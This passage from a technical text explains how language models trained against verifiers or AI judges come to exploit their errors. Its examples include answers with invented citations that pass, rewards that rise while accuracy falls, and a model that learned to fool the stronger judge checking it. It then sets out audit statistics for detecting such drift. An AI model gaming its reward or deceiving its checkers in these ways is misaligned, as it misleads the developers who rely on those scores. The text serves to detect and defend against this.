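| Stricter threshold for every input | 3 | 33% | 2 | 53% |

The 15 failures in the first row may have happened because the tasks had from two to 77 options, and one cutoff on the highest probability doesn't suit them all. The learned score also uses the number of options and the lead of the best option over the next. Its advantage on the smaller model is clear. The differences among the last three rows are small, the 27 tests reuse the same questions, and Saeed and colleagues found the last method only after looking at the results.

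The full system never exceeded the 5% limit, because it answered none of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. A count of violations therefore means little without the share of inputs answered.

### Outputs optimised against the verifier

Training a language model on a verifier's score changes which outputs score above the threshold. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct, 290 are wrong in ordinary ways and 10 are wrong but contain impressive invented citations. The verifier accepts all the correct answers, 2% of the ordinary wrong ones and all 10 with invented citations. About 16 of the 716 accepted answers, or 2%, are wrong.

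Training on the verifier's score makes invented citations more common. If 200 answers now contain them and another 100 are wrong in ordinary ways, the system accepts 902 answers, and 202 of those (22%) are wrong. The model gives as many correct answers as before, but a developer who watches only the verifier's results sees the accept rate rise from 72% to 90%, which looks like progress.

The form of the verifier's error matters more than its size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every score does no harm in best-of-N. Errors that favour some responses to a prompt over others do harm, and a model can learn to exploit them.

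Researchers call the result over-optimisation. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that raising a learned reward too far lowers a better measure of quality. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this happens in both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. Recent measurements show the same pattern with AI judges.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific prompts, each with a list of criteria for a good response. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked which criteria each response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also marked responses to a separate set of prompts. On medical prompts, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% near step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the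 weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On scientific prompts, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain this, since it would shift one curve without making the two diverge. In nearly all the disagreements, the cheap judge accepted a criterion that the stronger judge rejected. At the end of training, the cheap judge rejected at most 3% of the criteria that the stronger judge accepted. If a developer had accepted responses that met at least 70% of the criteria according to the cheap judge, the average late response would have passed, although the stronger judge credited it with less than a third of them. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so the true decline may be larger or smaller.

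Similar declines appear with labels that don't depend on a judge's preferences. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal question-answering model's reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent's share of exactly correct answers fell from about 27% to 20% between steps 500 and 1,000, even though its training score had risen to about 0.50.

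A verifier that is accurate on a fixed test set can still become unreliable during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used a trained verifier for mathematics answers that had done well on such tests. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards diverged from those GPT-4o gave the same answers, and GPT-4o's rewards later fell steeply. The rewards from a rule-based checker stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout. This can happen because accuracy depends on the outputs used to measure it, and benchmark outputs may differ a lot from those of the model in training (Razin, Wang and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, 2025).

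*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger judges greatly reduced the exploitation but did not end it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But judges who saw no criteria still preferred the untrained model's responses on 78% of prompts, so the criteria had left out something important.

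Other remedies change the training. Yang and colleagues dropped a random half of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick worked every time. For their largest model, this raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by 2 points on medical prompts and 7 on scientific ones, but the scientific score still fell 16 points from its peak. Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

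A separate verifier for the accept decision is a sensible precaution because the language model hasn't trained on that verifier's errors, but it isn't a guarantee. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model that was trained against one judge and also learned to fool the stronger judge that checked it, reaching a 90% win rate in creative writing.

A threshold can also stop working when the developer switches to a better language model. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each language model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would give. The scores of correct and wrong answers had shifted together, so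 a new threshold was enough. A new threshold would not be enough in the example with invented citations if those answers scored as high as the correct ones.

Pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to move, so when they accept too many wrong programs, only better tests can correct that. On a benchmark of short programs, Iyengar found that the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

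### Auditing and refitting

Developers can detect such failures by getting trusted labels for a random sample of accepted outputs at regular intervals. The labels should come from a person, an exact test or another source that the language model hasn't trained against. Labeling a smaller sample of rejected outputs shows whether the threshold has become too strict.

Small changes in a low error rate take many audits to detect. Suppose 2% of accepted outputs were wrong when the developer set the threshold, and the developer wants to know whether that rate has doubled to 4%. In 425 audits, the developer would expect 8.5 errors at the old rate and 17 at the new one. An alarm set at 14 or more errors goes off 80% of the time if the rate has doubled and 5% of the time if it hasn't changed.

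The 425-audit check assumes the old rate of 2% is known. If that rate is also a sample estimate, comparing two periods with the same reliability takes about 900 audits in each. Monitoring ten tasks separately takes ten times as many audits as monitoring one. A developer who runs the 425-audit check every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it makes sense to confirm an alarm with a second sample before refitting anything.

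At 50 audits a week, a doubling of the error rate takes about two months to detect. Larger increases show up sooner. A jump from 2% to 22%, as in the example with invented citations, would produce about 11 errors in the first 50 audits instead of 1.

Signals that need no labels can help show when a threshold has stopped holding. The simplest is the accept rate. The developer should track it for each task, because in the overall rate a rise on one task can hide a fall on another. A sudden change is a reason to audit more. A steady rate is less informative, because the share of accepted outputs that are wrong could double from 2% to 4% without changing it.

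Saeed and colleagues tested such signals on streams of 200 familiar inputs followed by 200 changed ones. Some signals measured how unusual or risky each input looked. These detected new subjects in nearly every stream, within about a dozen inputs, but almost never detected a change in the proportions of familiar topics, because each input still looked normal. Counting how often the model chose each topic detected that change in 95 to 99% of streams, after about 36 inputs, with false alarms in 6 to 10% of unchanged streams.

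The work needed to refit a threshold depends on what has changed. If the verifier has been upgraded, the developer only has to rescore the old labelled outputs. If the task mix has changed, the developer can reweight the old labels to the new proportions, provided every task has some labels. A new language model, or more drafts per prompt, makes the old outputs unrepresentative, so the developer has to label new ones. Until enough are labelled, the system can defer all outputs to the trusted check or use a stricter threshold.

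Refitting a threshold too early can do harm. After training their models on a new task, Saeed and colleagues set new thresholds with 160 labelled examples per task, aiming for an error rate of at most 10%. On financial news, the smaller model then answered 1% of the questions and got 40% of those wrong, and the larger one answered 7% and got 27% wrong. The models answered only about 5 and 22 questions, so the rates are rough, but the thresholds clearly did not keep errors within the limit.

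While a language model is still training against a verifier, audits have to be more frequent. In an experiment reported in *Checking the Checkers*, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, a check every 20 steps was frequent enough to show the peak near step 240, so a developer could have kept the model from that step instead of the worse one from step 600.
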